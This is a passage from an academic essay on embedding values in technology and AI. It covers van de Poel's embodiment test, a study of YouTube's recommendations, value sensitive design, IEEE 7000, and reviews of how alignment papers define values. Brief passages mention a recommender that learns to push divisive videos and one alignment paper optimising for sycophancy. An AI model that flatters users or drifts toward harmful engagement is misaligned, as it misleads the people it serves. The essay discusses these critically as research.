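The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, with Peter Kroes, proposed a stricter test than Brey's in 2014. Under their test, an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and if using it helps to realise the value because of that design. A sea dike meets this test for safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because its designers meant to help the patient but it does not. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody killing as a disvalue.

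The test distinguishes between the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies, and what happens when people use it. For example, one fatal crash doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe by design, because irregular use or exceptional circumstances may have caused the crash.

Van de Poel then extends the test to AI systems, which he treats as sociotechnical systems. He divides ordinary sociotechnical systems into technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, meaning the rules that people follow. AI systems also contain artificial agents, which are programs or robots that can act without direct control, respond to their surroundings and change their own behaviour. The rules in code that govern these agents are called technical norms. In van de Poel's view, designers can embed values in an artificial agent, but the agent can't embed values in anything else because it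 has no intentions. A technical norm embodies a value only if human designers wrote it for that value and following it helps to realise the value, so a norm that artificial agents develop among themselves doesn't embody one.

Hardly anyone designs a whole system of this kind from scratch. Van de Poel therefore says that a system embodies a value if it tends to realise that value because of the parts people designed for that purpose, even if its other parts have nothing to do with the value. He thinks researchers have focused too much on building ethics into the agents, and that the technical norms may be a better place for it.

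YouTube's treatment of children's videos appears to pass. *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2023) reports that an American law on children's privacy led the company to set apart videos "made for kids" and exclude them from several features that rely on collecting data. The law is an institution, the people who label the videos are human agents, and the recommender system, which chooses what to suggest next, is an artificial agent. The instruction to exclude the videos from those features is a technical norm.

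The purpose of that norm is to protect privacy. If people label the videos correctly and the program follows the norm, the company should collect less data about children as a result. The designers of the recommender system may have had different aims, and the company may only have wanted to obey the law, but a rule can have privacy as its purpose even if the people who adopt it don't care about privacy. If someone labels a cartoon wrongly, the system still embodies privacy but fails to realise it in that case.

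Van de Poel's own hard case is a recommender system whose designers want to serve their customers, but which regularly leads people into echo chambers. The system doesn't embody the value of truth, for example, because nobody designed it for truth and using it doesn't help people find the truth. Oddly, it doesn't embody untruth either, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel says only that it fails to embody a positive value, and that designers eventually acquire a duty to redesign a system that keeps causing harm.

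He keeps intention in the test because he thinks a bread knife would otherwise embody killing. But Brey's account avoids this result without mentioning intention, since killing is not a central use of bread knives. Misleading people, however, could be a regular result of using a recommender system as its owners expect. Brey could call that an embedded disvalue, which seems the more natural description.

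### Behaviour that no designer chose

Supporters of a new discipline can object that researchers who count only the values designers meant to include will miss what matters most about learned systems. Engineers train a system to meet an objective, and it may do so in ways nobody anticipated. A system trained to increase viewing time may come to recommend divisive videos because people keep watching them. Nobody wrote that tendency into the code, and it may surprise the engineers.

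Van de Poel anticipated part of this. He says an adaptive agent can "disembody" a value by changing until it no longer tends to realise that value. For instance, the bank's loan software might treat equally reliable applicants equally when installed, but stop doing so as it retrains on each month's repayments. He adds that agents that learn their values from their surroundings start with none embodied and may pick up bad ones. He proposes continued monitoring and redesign under human oversight, and perhaps some technical norms that the agents can't change. These precautions are sensible, but they don't explain where an unwanted tendency came from, which an engineer usually needs to know to remove it.

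The objection is weaker against Brey, who never required intention. But he thought researchers could identify embedded values largely without studying how people use a system. They can't do this with a recommender system, because its recommendations depend on what a huge number of people upload and watch.

### Tracing values through YouTube

Rieder and colleagues, who come from media studies, law and computer science, adapt to AI a method called encircling, which was developed by researchers who study secretive security organisations. Because these researchers can't get at a secret directly, they approach it from many sides and treat an organisation's choice of what to disclose as evidence. The AI version combines eight approaches in three layers, moving from the wider engineering field to the working system. Rieder and colleagues try it out on YouTube's recommendations, which a company executive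 said in 2018 drove over 70% of viewing time.

One way to study what engineers know and take for granted before they join a company is to read the field's history. In 1983, a system called Grundy recommended novels by comparing a profile of the reader with descriptions that people had written for each book. In 1994, GroupLens instead compared users with one another and recommended what similar users had liked, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. Nobody had to classify the items, but the system had no information about what they contained. Rieder and colleagues think this partly explains why current systems have such difficulty with misinformation and political extremism.

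Current textbooks are another source. One handbook lists 14 properties that engineers might design a recommender system for, including accuracy, diversity, novelty and privacy, and discusses the trade-offs between them. Researchers can use this list of options to notice which ones a particular company leaves out. They can also build small recommender systems from free software and public data to see what happens when they change the objective.

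The next layer is the company itself, which would be best studied through interviews and observation. Nick Seaver interviewed about 40 people for his study of a smaller recommendation company, where nobody fully understood how the system worked. YouTube is unlikely to allow such access, but its engineers do publish, and Rieder and colleagues compare three of their papers. In 2010 the engineers wanted users to understand why the site had recommended a video. They later dropped this aim and stopped mentioning privacy. By 2016 they preferred viewing time to clicks as a measure of success, because clicks rewarded misleading titles. In 2019 they distinguished engagement, such as clicking on a video, from satisfaction, such as liking it.

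People who make videos for a living swap theories about how the site recommends videos, and researchers can learn from this gossip too. For example, some video makers thought the site favoured beauty content.

Researchers should also look at money and law. Advertising brought YouTube $15 billion in 2019, which gives the company a strong reason to keep people watching. But advertisers have left the site after public outrage, and the company has become more willing to make editorial decisions. In 2019 it said it was limiting recommendations of videos that promote phony miracle cures or claim the earth is flat.

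The last layer is the working system, and its interface is the easiest part to examine. When Rieder and colleagues examined the site, a user could mark a single video as uninteresting but couldn't replace the personalised home page with a page of subscriptions. In Akrich's terms, the script is written for a viewer who accepts what the site offers.

Researchers can also collect large numbers of recommendations and look for patterns. The studies that Rieder and colleagues cite generally support the suspicion that YouTube recommends radicalising videos. Rieder's earlier work on YouTube search found that the results swung between recent, often divisive videos and more traditional news sources.

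Together these findings give a plausible history of a tendency that could have arisen without anyone choosing it. Engineers had adopted a technique that ignores content, the company rewarded viewing time, and viewers watched divisive videos. Someone looking only for intended values would have stopped at the engineers' stated aims. The method partly answers the objection, because it shows that researchers can use existing methods to study a learned tendency and say something useful about its origins.

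But they have not demonstrated the cause. Rieder and his co-authors say they can't explain YouTube's recommendations by listing causal factors, and that it is exceedingly difficult to tell whose values are at work when YouTube recommends radical videos. To find out whether the viewing-time objective was responsible, someone would have to change it, keep everything else the same and compare the results. YouTube's engineers run comparisons on the live site, but outsiders can only experiment with small models.

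Rieder and colleagues also suppose that YouTube's engineers know broadly how the system behaves, and infer that what outsiders observe is intended. That inference goes too far, because engineers who know about a harm and leave it alone may well be responsible for it, but they didn't necessarily intend it.

The YouTube study is also only a sketch. It says that each step could be a research paper in its own right, and it compares the effort a full study would take to a four-year investigation of Spotify. It leaves out the system's effects on society and offers no way to decide which of the values it identifies are acceptable, so somebody would still have to do the work at Brey's theoretical and application levels.

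The way Rieder and colleagues worked is awkward for both sides of the debate. They wanted the methods of their three disciplines to stay recognisable and did not try to merge them into a single perspective. Supporters of a new discipline complain about this sort of collaboration, in which everyone leaves with the methods they brought. Yet it produced a fuller account of YouTube than media studies, law or computer science would probably have produced alone. The account's main gap is the lack of an experiment linking the objective to the behaviour, which computer scientists already know how to run if a company lets them.

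## What human-computer interaction and software engineering already do

The researchers who traced values through YouTube were outsiders studying a finished system. Since the 1990s, people in human-computer interaction, the field that studies and designs how people use computers, have tried to consider values while designers can still change the system. More recently, software engineers have tried to treat values as requirements, like speed or reliability. If these methods work, people can already turn the concept of a value into code, and the case for a new discipline is much weaker.

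### From informed consent to a browser sidebar

The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed at the University of Washington. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three investigations, which designers combine and repeat during a project. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people affected, using interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. In a technical investigation, they study how existing features of the technology help or hinder a value, or build features that support it better.

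Designers also have to think about people who never use the system, whom Friedman and colleagues call indirect stakeholders. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often considered doctors, nurses and insurers but thought too little about patients' privacy.

The clearest example of the method concerns cookies. American surveys from 2000 found that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman and others, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, set out to design a browser that supported informed consent. Brey's browser would not have been enough, because it refuses cookies and so makes the decision for the user.

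The team first split informed consent into five criteria, drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for protecting research participants. Users are informed if the site discloses the likely benefits and harms and they understand them. They consent if nobody controls or coerces them, they are capable of deciding, and they have a clear opportunity to say yes or no and to withdraw later.

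The team then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer changed between 1995 and 1999. Both improved by showing users more of what cookies were doing and giving them more ways to refuse cookies. But neither browser explained the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies (those from a company other than the site they were visiting) one at a time. Both browsers also still accepted every cookie by default, without notifying the user.

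Next, the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, coloured red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click an entry to read about that cookie and manage it, or ignore it and keep reading the page.

While building this, the team tested early versions and found that their five criteria were incomplete. If a browser asks about every trivial cookie, people may stop paying attention and accept or refuse everything by rote, including serious requests. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

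In this case, a definition from research ethics led to changes in the software, and testing the software then led to changes in the definition. Awad and colleagues could only imagine this happening with kidney exchanges. The case counts against the premise that philosophers and engineers keep the same methods after collaborating.

But the project was only a proof of concept. Its sidebar shows that designers can build a value into an interface, but not that users made better decisions because of it. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) recall in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that many people had claimed designers couldn't work with values explicitly, so early projects counted as successes if they showed that it was possible. The harder questions now are how to do it well and what difference it makes. Friedman and colleagues want a collection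 of projects that includes failures, since design researchers usually publish only successful cases.

### Whose values, and who decides between them

Critics have asked whose values the method serves. Friedman and colleagues give designers a list of 13 values to consider, including privacy, trust, autonomy, calmness and environmental sustainability. Christopher Le Dantec and his co-authors objected in 2009 that designers who start with a list may miss what matters to the people they are designing for, an objection similar to Introna's against Brey. Friedman and colleagues had already said that the list was a prompt and that perhaps no list could be complete.

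They also recommend interviews in which the researcher keeps asking why. An older woman might be happy for a camera in her home to show her family that she has a visitor, but not who it is. Asked why, she might say she has a new friend and it's none of their business. This is a good way to discover values that aren't on the list, but the designers still choose whom to interview. Friedman and colleagues admit that for some systems practically everyone is an indirect stakeholder. They suggest prioritizing people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

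In 2012 Alan Borning, one of the method's developers, and Michael Muller accepted part of the criticism. They asked researchers to give participants a stronger voice in published accounts and to make their own voice clearer.

Borning and Muller also wanted to soften the method's claim that some values are universal. Friedman and colleagues had made this claim only about certain values, and as a finding of psychology and anthropology rather than a philosophical truth. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms but have conventions that protect some forms of privacy. Friedman and colleagues add that the more abstractly people describe a value, the more universal it looks. This seems right, but it makes universality less useful to a designer, who has to build something concrete. The bank may know that everyone values privacy but not whether a borrower's husband should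 be able to see her application.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits warned that if values are whatever people consider important in life, designers may confuse what people prefer with what is morally right. If most of the bank's staff and customers thought it important to keep out applicants from one district, the designers would learn this from their interviews and have no reason, under that definition, to reject it as a value. In their 2019 book, Friedman and David Hendry answered such critics by saying that the method now included a commitment to human well-being, justice and dignity. That commitment presumably rules out the bank's policy, but people who all care about justice can still disagree about who should get a loan.

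The method also gives limited help when values conflict. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict as a limit on the possible designs instead of a choice between two values, and to have the stakeholders discuss it if no design satisfies everyone. Researchers later added a procedure called value dams and flows, in which designers first discard any option that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, then favour the options that many of them like. This is easy to apply, but it depends on how strongly people object, not on whether they have a good reason. A few loan officers who hated explaining refusals could stop the bank from explaining them.

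UrbanSim, a simulation for comparing plans for roads and land use, handles conflict differently. Residents disagree about issues like affordable housing, property rights and open space, so its designers committed to only three values: fairness, accountability and democracy. They left the rest to users, who choose from a large set of indicators, such as acres of rural land lost each year, and judge each plan by the ones they care about. The three values still affected the engineering. For instance, leaving out walking would have favoured cars, but modelling journeys on foot requires a finer-grained map.

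This approach works because UrbanSim only informs a public decision. The bank's software has to recommend approving or refusing each applicant, so someone has to choose between the values beforehand. In 2021 Friedman and colleagues still listed prioritising values and dealing with tensions between them among the method's eight grand challenges. Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* reviews 30 years of research and describes continuing disagreements over terms, what indicates that a value is present, and whose values to consider.

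### Agre's critical technical practice

Engineers can follow value sensitive design without changing how they define the technical problem. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, thought they should question that definition too. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he described how AI researchers had come to treat nearly all action as planning, in which a person or robot works out a series of steps and then carries them out. They used the word "plan" both for a structure in a program and for something people do in daily life. This made the program look like an explanation of daily life, and made it hard for researchers to see that people often act without a plan.

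Agre noticed this partly by reading philosophy and sociology. He and David Chapman then applied this criticism of the field's vocabulary in building Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A conventional planner would have given each bee and block its own label and worked out the moves in advance. Pengi instead tracked things by their current role, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin, and responded as the game changed.

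Agre said that critical technical practice needs people with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in criticism. At the bank, a team using value sensitive design might ask applicants what they consider fair and adjust the threshold based on their answers. An engineer who followed Agre would also ask why the software treats each applicant as having a fixed likelihood of repaying, when that likelihood depends partly on the interest rate and payment dates the bank sets. She might then write software that searches for terms on which the applicant could repay, and refuses only if it finds none. This approach might or might not leave borrowers better off, but the team could have missed it even after months of interviews about the threshold.

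A good conceptual investigation could perhaps have reached the same question. But Agre makes questioning the field's basic concepts part of an engineer's job. This is demanding, because engineers have to take criticism of their own field seriously and still build things that work. Phoebe Sengers and her colleagues later brought Agre's ideas into human-computer interaction under the name "reflective design", but his approach is hard to turn into a procedure a company could teach.

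Both sides of the debate over a new discipline can cite Agre. His technical education didn't teach him how to criticise AI, so he had to learn that elsewhere, which suggests a gap in training. But the program Pengi was persuasive because he was an AI researcher as well as a critic, and a separate discipline might have trained him for only one of those roles.

### Values as software requirements

Software engineers generally want a requirement, a statement of what a system must do or be like, to be precise enough to test. *Operationalizing human values in software* (2018), a research roadmap, lists three obstacles to treating values this way. Values are hard to define in a usable form, people make most design decisions without considering them, and they are hard to detect or quantify in software. The roadmap proposes research to define values in practical terms, bring them into design and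 measure them throughout development. It is only an agenda, but it covers most of the steps from defining a value to implementing it in code, and it would leave that work with software engineers.

For *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, Harsha Perera and colleagues classified 1,350 papers published in leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018 by which value, if any, each dealt with directly. They used a list of values based on Schwartz's theory. Only 16% of the papers dealt directly with a value, and the share was higher at conferences than in journals. Most of the values had very few papers or none.

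The 16% figure is weak evidence of neglect. A paper on how to make programs compile faster has no particular reason to discuss social justice, and nobody knows what the right share would be. The uneven coverage is stronger evidence, because researchers who did study values concentrated on a few of them. The figures are also several years old, and because they describe research, they don't measure how often programmers think about values at work.

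Researchers at Lancaster University studied the people who make software. *Values in Computing* (Ferrario, Simm and colleagues, 2017), a workshop proposal written with colleagues from Vienna, points out that commercial success is easier to quantify than social justice or care for the environment, so people often dismiss those two for lack of evidence. Programmers may also not know that a value is at stake. An Android developer could turn a phone's location into a street address with a few lines of code, but those lines sent the user's precise location to another organisation, and the tutorials didn't fully explain what would happen to it there.

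Ferrario and colleagues proposed that people map all the values in a project before judging any of them. They also planned to ask about 80 people, mainly in their own departments, which values they held and which they thought their institution held. The comparison is useful because a large difference would suggest that people are working against their own convictions. In a later study, Emily Winter and other Lancaster researchers had 12 software practitioners rank statements about values and found three broad patterns. Twelve people are too few to represent a profession, and the rankings describe the practitioners, not their software.

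*An Essay on Human Values in HCI* (Pereira, Baranauskas and Liu, 2018) suggests using "ideal rules", a term from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, as an intermediate step in turning values into requirements. Most norms concern what people should do, but an ideal rule concerns what a good thing of some kind should be like. A team might say that an ideal social network is private, accessible and free of offensive content, and then refine each property until an inspector could judge whether the network has it. Pereira and colleagues think that students and professionals in computing may find this less abstract than talking about values.

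The IEEE 7000 standard, published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a more complete procedure. A team first describes how and where people will use the system and identifies the stakeholders. It then asks what good or harm the system might do, how it might affect people's characters, and which duties it might breach. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team groups the answers under core values, ranks the values with the support of senior managers, and writes ethical value requirements for them. Engineers then translate these into system requirements and look for risks to each value. The team keeps a record throughout, so that anyone can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

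Suppose the bank's applicants say that refusal letters make them feel powerless. The team might record this under autonomy and write an ethical requirement that applicants can find out why they were refused and challenge the decision. The engineers could then specify that every letter must give the main reasons for the refusal, and that a member of staff must review any challenge within ten days. A tester can check both of these, but the bank would have to ask applicants whether they feel less powerless.

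IEEE 7000 contains no specific guidance on how to design algorithms for values such as fairness or privacy, so engineers still have to choose a definition of fairness themselves. A company could also follow the whole procedure and still rank fairness near the bottom of its priorities.

### Why companies leave the tools unused

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods for value sensitive design alone. Some practitioners use them, and *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, a talk based on eight years of practice, presents the approach as suitable and productive for research on social change. But Pereira and colleagues cite several researchers who see a gap between research and practice and blame it on a lack of guidance on which values matter in a given project and how to design for them.

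Studies of people working in companies suggest another explanation. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) recounts the experience of Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She told Wong in 2018 that she and her co-workers had learned that a client who wanted help with its software was involved in harming migrant families at borders. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to the work, and her immediate manager was supportive. But a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs, because otherwise anyone might refuse work that conflicted with their personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead.

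Francine had noticed the problem and raised it, as most design methods expect people to do. Wong argues that researchers usually design these methods for an imagined worker with the power to change a product, and often test them in laboratories or classrooms. He cites studies in which engineers kept quiet because they feared losing their income or their right to stay in the country. Companies also reorganise so often that individual advocates struggle to change anything.

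Even a welcome tool, such as a fairness checklist, creates extra work. Somebody has to adapt it to the company's way of working, persuade colleagues to use it, and avoid a reputation for being difficult. This work is often outside people's formal duties, and members of groups underrepresented in the industry do more of it.

Wong therefore wants researchers to work less on tools and more on what he calls infrastructure, meaning the procedures, colleagues, standards and laws that determine what workers can do. For example, managers could count work on values in performance reviews. Tools could also help people find allies. In one study, teams from several companies played a game about the possible harms of AI. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change any products directly but might help employees with criticisms find one another.

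Laws can also give employees a chance to raise concerns. Data protection laws often require companies to assess a product's effects on privacy, and some employees have used these assessments to raise questions about fairness. Europe's data protection law also gave North American developers a chance to influence how their companies interpreted the spirit of the law. These examples show that employees gained influence over discussions, but not that products improved. Wong also draws mostly on American companies, where workers have few legal protections, so employees elsewhere may find it easier to object.

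The developers of value sensitive design have come to share some of these concerns. In their original account, Friedman and colleagues recognised that values may conflict with economic objectives and power, and hoped designers could help by showing that a better alternative was possible. If a standards committee claimed that a protocol with poor privacy was the only reasonable choice, critics could point to another one that worked. This would help against people who are mistaken about the options, but Francine's managers already knew they could turn the client down. By 2021 Friedman and colleagues conceded that the method had not directly addressed power, and that many projects had assumed existing policies and laws would support "doing the right thing".

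### Missing knowledge or missing authority

One way to tell a lack of knowledge from a lack of authority is to ask whether knowing more would have changed the outcome. Francine's company would still have hired the contractor even if she had held a doctorate in values and software. The Android developer, however, might have chosen another way to find the address if they had known where the location data went.

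Many cases involve both a lack of theory and a company's choices. Browser makers in the 1990s had no detailed account of informed consent online, and Friedman's team developed one. But the team also found that new browsers accepted all cookies by default, which a company could change without any new theory if its managers wanted to.

The studies of practitioners probably exaggerate the importance of authority. Researchers studying work on values tend to interview people like Francine, who have recognised a problem and met resistance. A programmer who has never noticed a problem has no such experience to describe, and may see no reason to be interviewed. Lack of knowledge is therefore harder to find through interviews, even if it is more common.

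Still, a lack of authority seems to be the main obstacle for people who already know that something is wrong. There are also real gaps in knowledge, especially about how to settle conflicts and how to check whether the finished software still reflects a value. People in human-computer interaction and software engineering are already working on both, and the cookie project shows that they can make progress. A new discipline might speed up this work, but it could not have helped Francine in the same way.

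The new discipline might help people like her indirectly. In many places the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the design of certain structures. Legislators could grant engineers that authority only because there were already recognised experts. The voluntary risk management framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology already recommends that companies include human factors experts in AI projects. Graduates in values and software could one day have a legal power to approve or block systems such as the bank's, but legislators would have to create that power and could give it to software engineers or auditors instead.

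## How alignment researchers treat values, according to recent reviews

Smart and colleagues checked 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't explain what they mean by a value. This is probably the best evidence the founders of a new discipline have that current research leaves a gap. Two other recent reviews, based on different samples, help to show how large the gap is and whether the missing knowledge exists elsewhere.

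### Counting definitions in 94 papers

Smart and colleagues started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human preferences: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and two from 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They collected 576 papers on value alignment, published between 2016 and 2024, that cite this work. They then discarded those that used the term only in passing, which left 94.

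Two of the authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Their first list had no question about whether a paper defined values, because they assumed any paper on value alignment would. They added one after a first round of reading.

The table gives the main results and how often two raters chose the same answer.

| Topic | Result | Agreement between raters |
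|---|---|---|
| Definition or description of value | Missing from 79% of papers | 75% |
| Whether values are measurable | 90% treat them as measurable | 89% |
| Preferences or principles | 82% use preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Utility maximisation | 87% use it | 84% |
| Whose values the system should follow | 91% name no particular group | 80% |
| Individual or collective values | Most take an individual approach | 61% |
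| Thin or thick account of value | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
| Fixed or changing values | 53% treat them as fixed | 51% |
| Number of human raters | 29 of the 94 papers give it | 64% |

Utility maximisation here means scoring outcomes and training the system to get the highest score it can. A thin account of value keeps only a ranking or score, while a thick one also describes the reasons and circumstances that give the value its meaning. For example, a thin account of the bank's refusal letters might record that 70% of applicants preferred the shorter version. A thick one might add that the longer letter listed their debts, and that many applicants had to ask a relative to translate it.

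The rubric also covered whether a paper treats value as one thing or many, and whether its authors think AI should follow human values at all. Raters agreed only 54% and 57% of the time on these questions, so a count of the papers taking each position would be unreliable. A few papers suggested that AI models could develop values of their own.

The papers define a better answer in very different ways. In one paper, the qualities to optimise included concision, humour and sycophancy, though few people would call sycophancy a value.

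"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) is unusually clear about whose preferences it used. It states that the procedure matched GPT-3, an early language model, to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

When papers gave the number of human raters, it was usually below 100, though one project used 13,000. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers gave the number and that 77% of the papers using human raters left it out. These figures are inconsistent, because together they imply that about 126 papers used human raters, and the sample contained only 94 papers.

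Some researchers have replaced human judges with other AI models because they consider people too expensive, slow or unreliable. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans". If the bank trained a chatbot this way to explain its refusals, it could complete the training without hearing from anyone it had refused.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Some of these results follow from how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. Papers that build on preference training will nearly always use preferences and maximise a score. Smart and colleagues don't find the figure for utility maximisation surprising. If they had started from four papers on machine ethics, both figures would probably have been lower.

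The 79% figure is more informative, because researchers can define values even when they use preference training. It is also better evidence of neglect than Perera and colleagues' 16% figure for software engineering, because every paper in the alignment sample was supposed to be about values.

But the raters often disagreed about what counts as defining a value. They agreed 75% of the time, while two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree about 67% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for each question average about 70%.

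If researchers write that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, they have named three values without saying what a value is, and raters could disagree about whether that counts as a description. The true share of papers without a definition could therefore differ noticeably from 79%, although it seems unlikely that a careful reader would miss many clear definitions.

The raters were also the authors, who had set out to criticise the field's reliance on economic theory. They acknowledge that they may have applied different criteria, and they didn't resolve every disagreement. Raters with no stake in the argument might have been more generous, especially when judging whether an account of value was thin or thick.

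The sample also stops in 2024, so it leaves out newer work. Smart and colleagues think the recent "pluralist turn", in which researchers try to accommodate people with different values, still rests on the same economic ideas.

### A wider search

Dönmez and Falenska searched the ACL Anthology, a large collection of research on language processing, for papers on alignment. The Anthology had added 37,260 entries between 2022 and August 2025, of which 34,135 had an abstract in English. A keyword search for terms related to alignment, values, morality and preferences reduced these to 1,089, and removing irrelevant topics such as machine translation left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment, 206 of them purely technical. Dönmez and Falenska excluded those 206 and ten papers that went beyond text, and analysed the remaining 281.

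They think alignment researchers should specify four things. Suppose the bank does train a chatbot to explain refusals:

- **The alignment target** is the behaviour the bank wants, such as giving applicants the true reason.
- **The normative concept** is the value, norm or moral judgement behind the target. Here it might be the judgement that lying is wrong.
- **The methodology** is how the bank trains and tests the chatbot, perhaps by asking customers to compare pairs of answers.
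- **The theoretical framework** justifies these choices. It would have to explain why customers' comparisons are a good guide to honesty, since customers might simply prefer the kinder answer.

Many papers didn't even make their target clear. The students could give a paper several labels, and the most common was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 of the 281 papers. Safety came next with 62, and only 15 papers had "value" as a target.

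The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimising for preferences. Of these, 39 were mainly about learning from human feedback and 36 about the quality of preference data or the ranking of answers. The papers often acknowledged that people disagree and that goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, but they generally modelled the disagreement through ratings and didn't study the values or norms behind it.

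Papers on safety had a similar problem. Researchers often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether the standards suited the people who would use the system.

Dönmez and Falenska read the 66 papers on values, morality and culture most closely, where one would expect the most theory. They cite 24 papers that ground their concepts in an established theory, often by adapting surveys or questionnaires from the social sciences. Another 8 define a concept for one setting, such as a company's stated values, and 34 define it loosely. If these citations are representative, about a third of the researchers who directly study such concepts use existing theories. Those studying morality did so more often than those studying values.

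This review is limited to English-language papers from one archive. Dönmez and Falenska also left the word "norm" out of their search because it brought up too many irrelevant papers, so they may have missed research on norms. Since the students worked from titles and abstracts, some of the 69 underspecified papers may explain their target in the full text. The students reached a kappa of 0.80 on which papers were about alignment, up from 0.55 before they discussed their disagreements, but this figure does not measure how reliably they labelled the targets.

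Still, the two reviews used different samples and different raters and found similar vagueness, so it is hard to attribute the result to the choice of four papers or to the raters' views.

### Translation between fields

A third review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), gives a somewhat different picture. It draws on 172 papers, found mostly by searching computer science publications up to November 2023. One researcher coded 85 of them in full. Most of the papers based their idea of values on Schwartz's theory. McKinlay and colleagues attribute this to the strong evidence for the theory and a structure that suits computers.

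This is consistent with the other reviews, because McKinlay and colleagues generally chose papers whose authors had tried to define value alignment. It suggests that researchers who want a theory of values tend to take the most convenient one. Even in this more careful sample, researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

McKinlay and colleagues say that the main barrier to interdisciplinary work is translating ideas between fields. They cite Iyad Rahwan's point that people in the humanities are good at recognising moral problems but can struggle to describe them in a way engineers can use, while engineers don't always describe their systems in a way people in the humanities can assess. They also note that researchers who want AI to copy how the brain makes decisions lack an accurate formal account of the brain.

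These difficulties are quite different. An engineer and a philosopher might learn to understand each other after a year on the same project, but conversation won't help an engineer copy a process that neuroscientists can't yet describe.

People from different fields can also misunderstand each other when they use the same word to mean different things. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares what different disciplines mean by fairness. Lawyers often ask whether an institution followed the same procedure for everyone and avoided using protected characteristics such as race. Social scientists look at power, institutions and social relationships. Philosophers ask what people deserve or would agree to, and quantitative researchers treat fairness as a mathematical property of an allocation or a model.

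All four could examine the bank's loan software and reach different verdicts while agreeing on all the facts. The lawyer might find that it ignores race, as the law requires, while the sociologist finds that it refuses people from a district that banks have avoided for decades. Mulligan and colleagues think this kind of confusion partly explains the bitter arguments over COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice, because the participants hadn't made clear how they were judging fairness.

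If every alignment researcher defined "value", their papers would be clearer, but their results still might not be comparable because the definitions could differ. One researcher might mean whatever people choose, another what people say matters to them, and a third what people ought to care about.

Mulligan and colleagues propose a shared set of questions to help people from different fields identify which kind of fairness they are discussing. They say explicitly that they don't want to integrate the disciplines. In their view, each definition involves political choices, which are easier to see and dispute if the definitions remain separate. They also observe that researchers faced with an ambiguous term often fall back on their own discipline's idea of rigour and expect it to convince everyone else. A new discipline might train people to understand all four meanings of fairness, but it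 might also introduce its own definition.

### Missing, unread or left out on purpose

Some researchers leave values undefined deliberately, so the evidence above doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper whose authors assumed they didn't need to settle philosophical questions about human values before aligning a very capable AI system well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2018 paper, other researchers claimed their method was neutral between ethical views, provided that people gave it enough feedback.

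This division of labour is reasonable in principle, just as someone can design a better ballot paper without a theory of democracy. But it works only if somebody else takes on the question of values and the method is neutral. Smart and colleagues deny that it is neutral, because they think preference training assumes that values belong to individuals and fit on a single scale. McKinlay and colleagues add that any way of combining people's values may favour some people over others. For example, an engineer who averages everyone's ratings is deciding whose wishes count, even if she regards the choice as purely technical.

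Leaving values undefined also makes companies' claims harder to check. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

In many other cases, the knowledge seems to exist but alignment researchers haven't read it. Smart and colleagues could write their rubric only because philosophers and anthropologists had already worked out its distinctions. Smart and colleagues say that anthropology has perhaps more theory and evidence about human values than any other field, and that alignment researchers have ignored it.

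Dönmez and Falenska likewise list more than a dozen theories of values, norms and morality and match some of them to design decisions. The philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality could supply a minimum set of universal rules against serious harm, deception and coercion. Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures could suggest how direct a chatbot should be in a given country, though Dönmez and Falenska warn against assuming that every user fits the national pattern. Both teams want alignment researchers to use more work from other fields.

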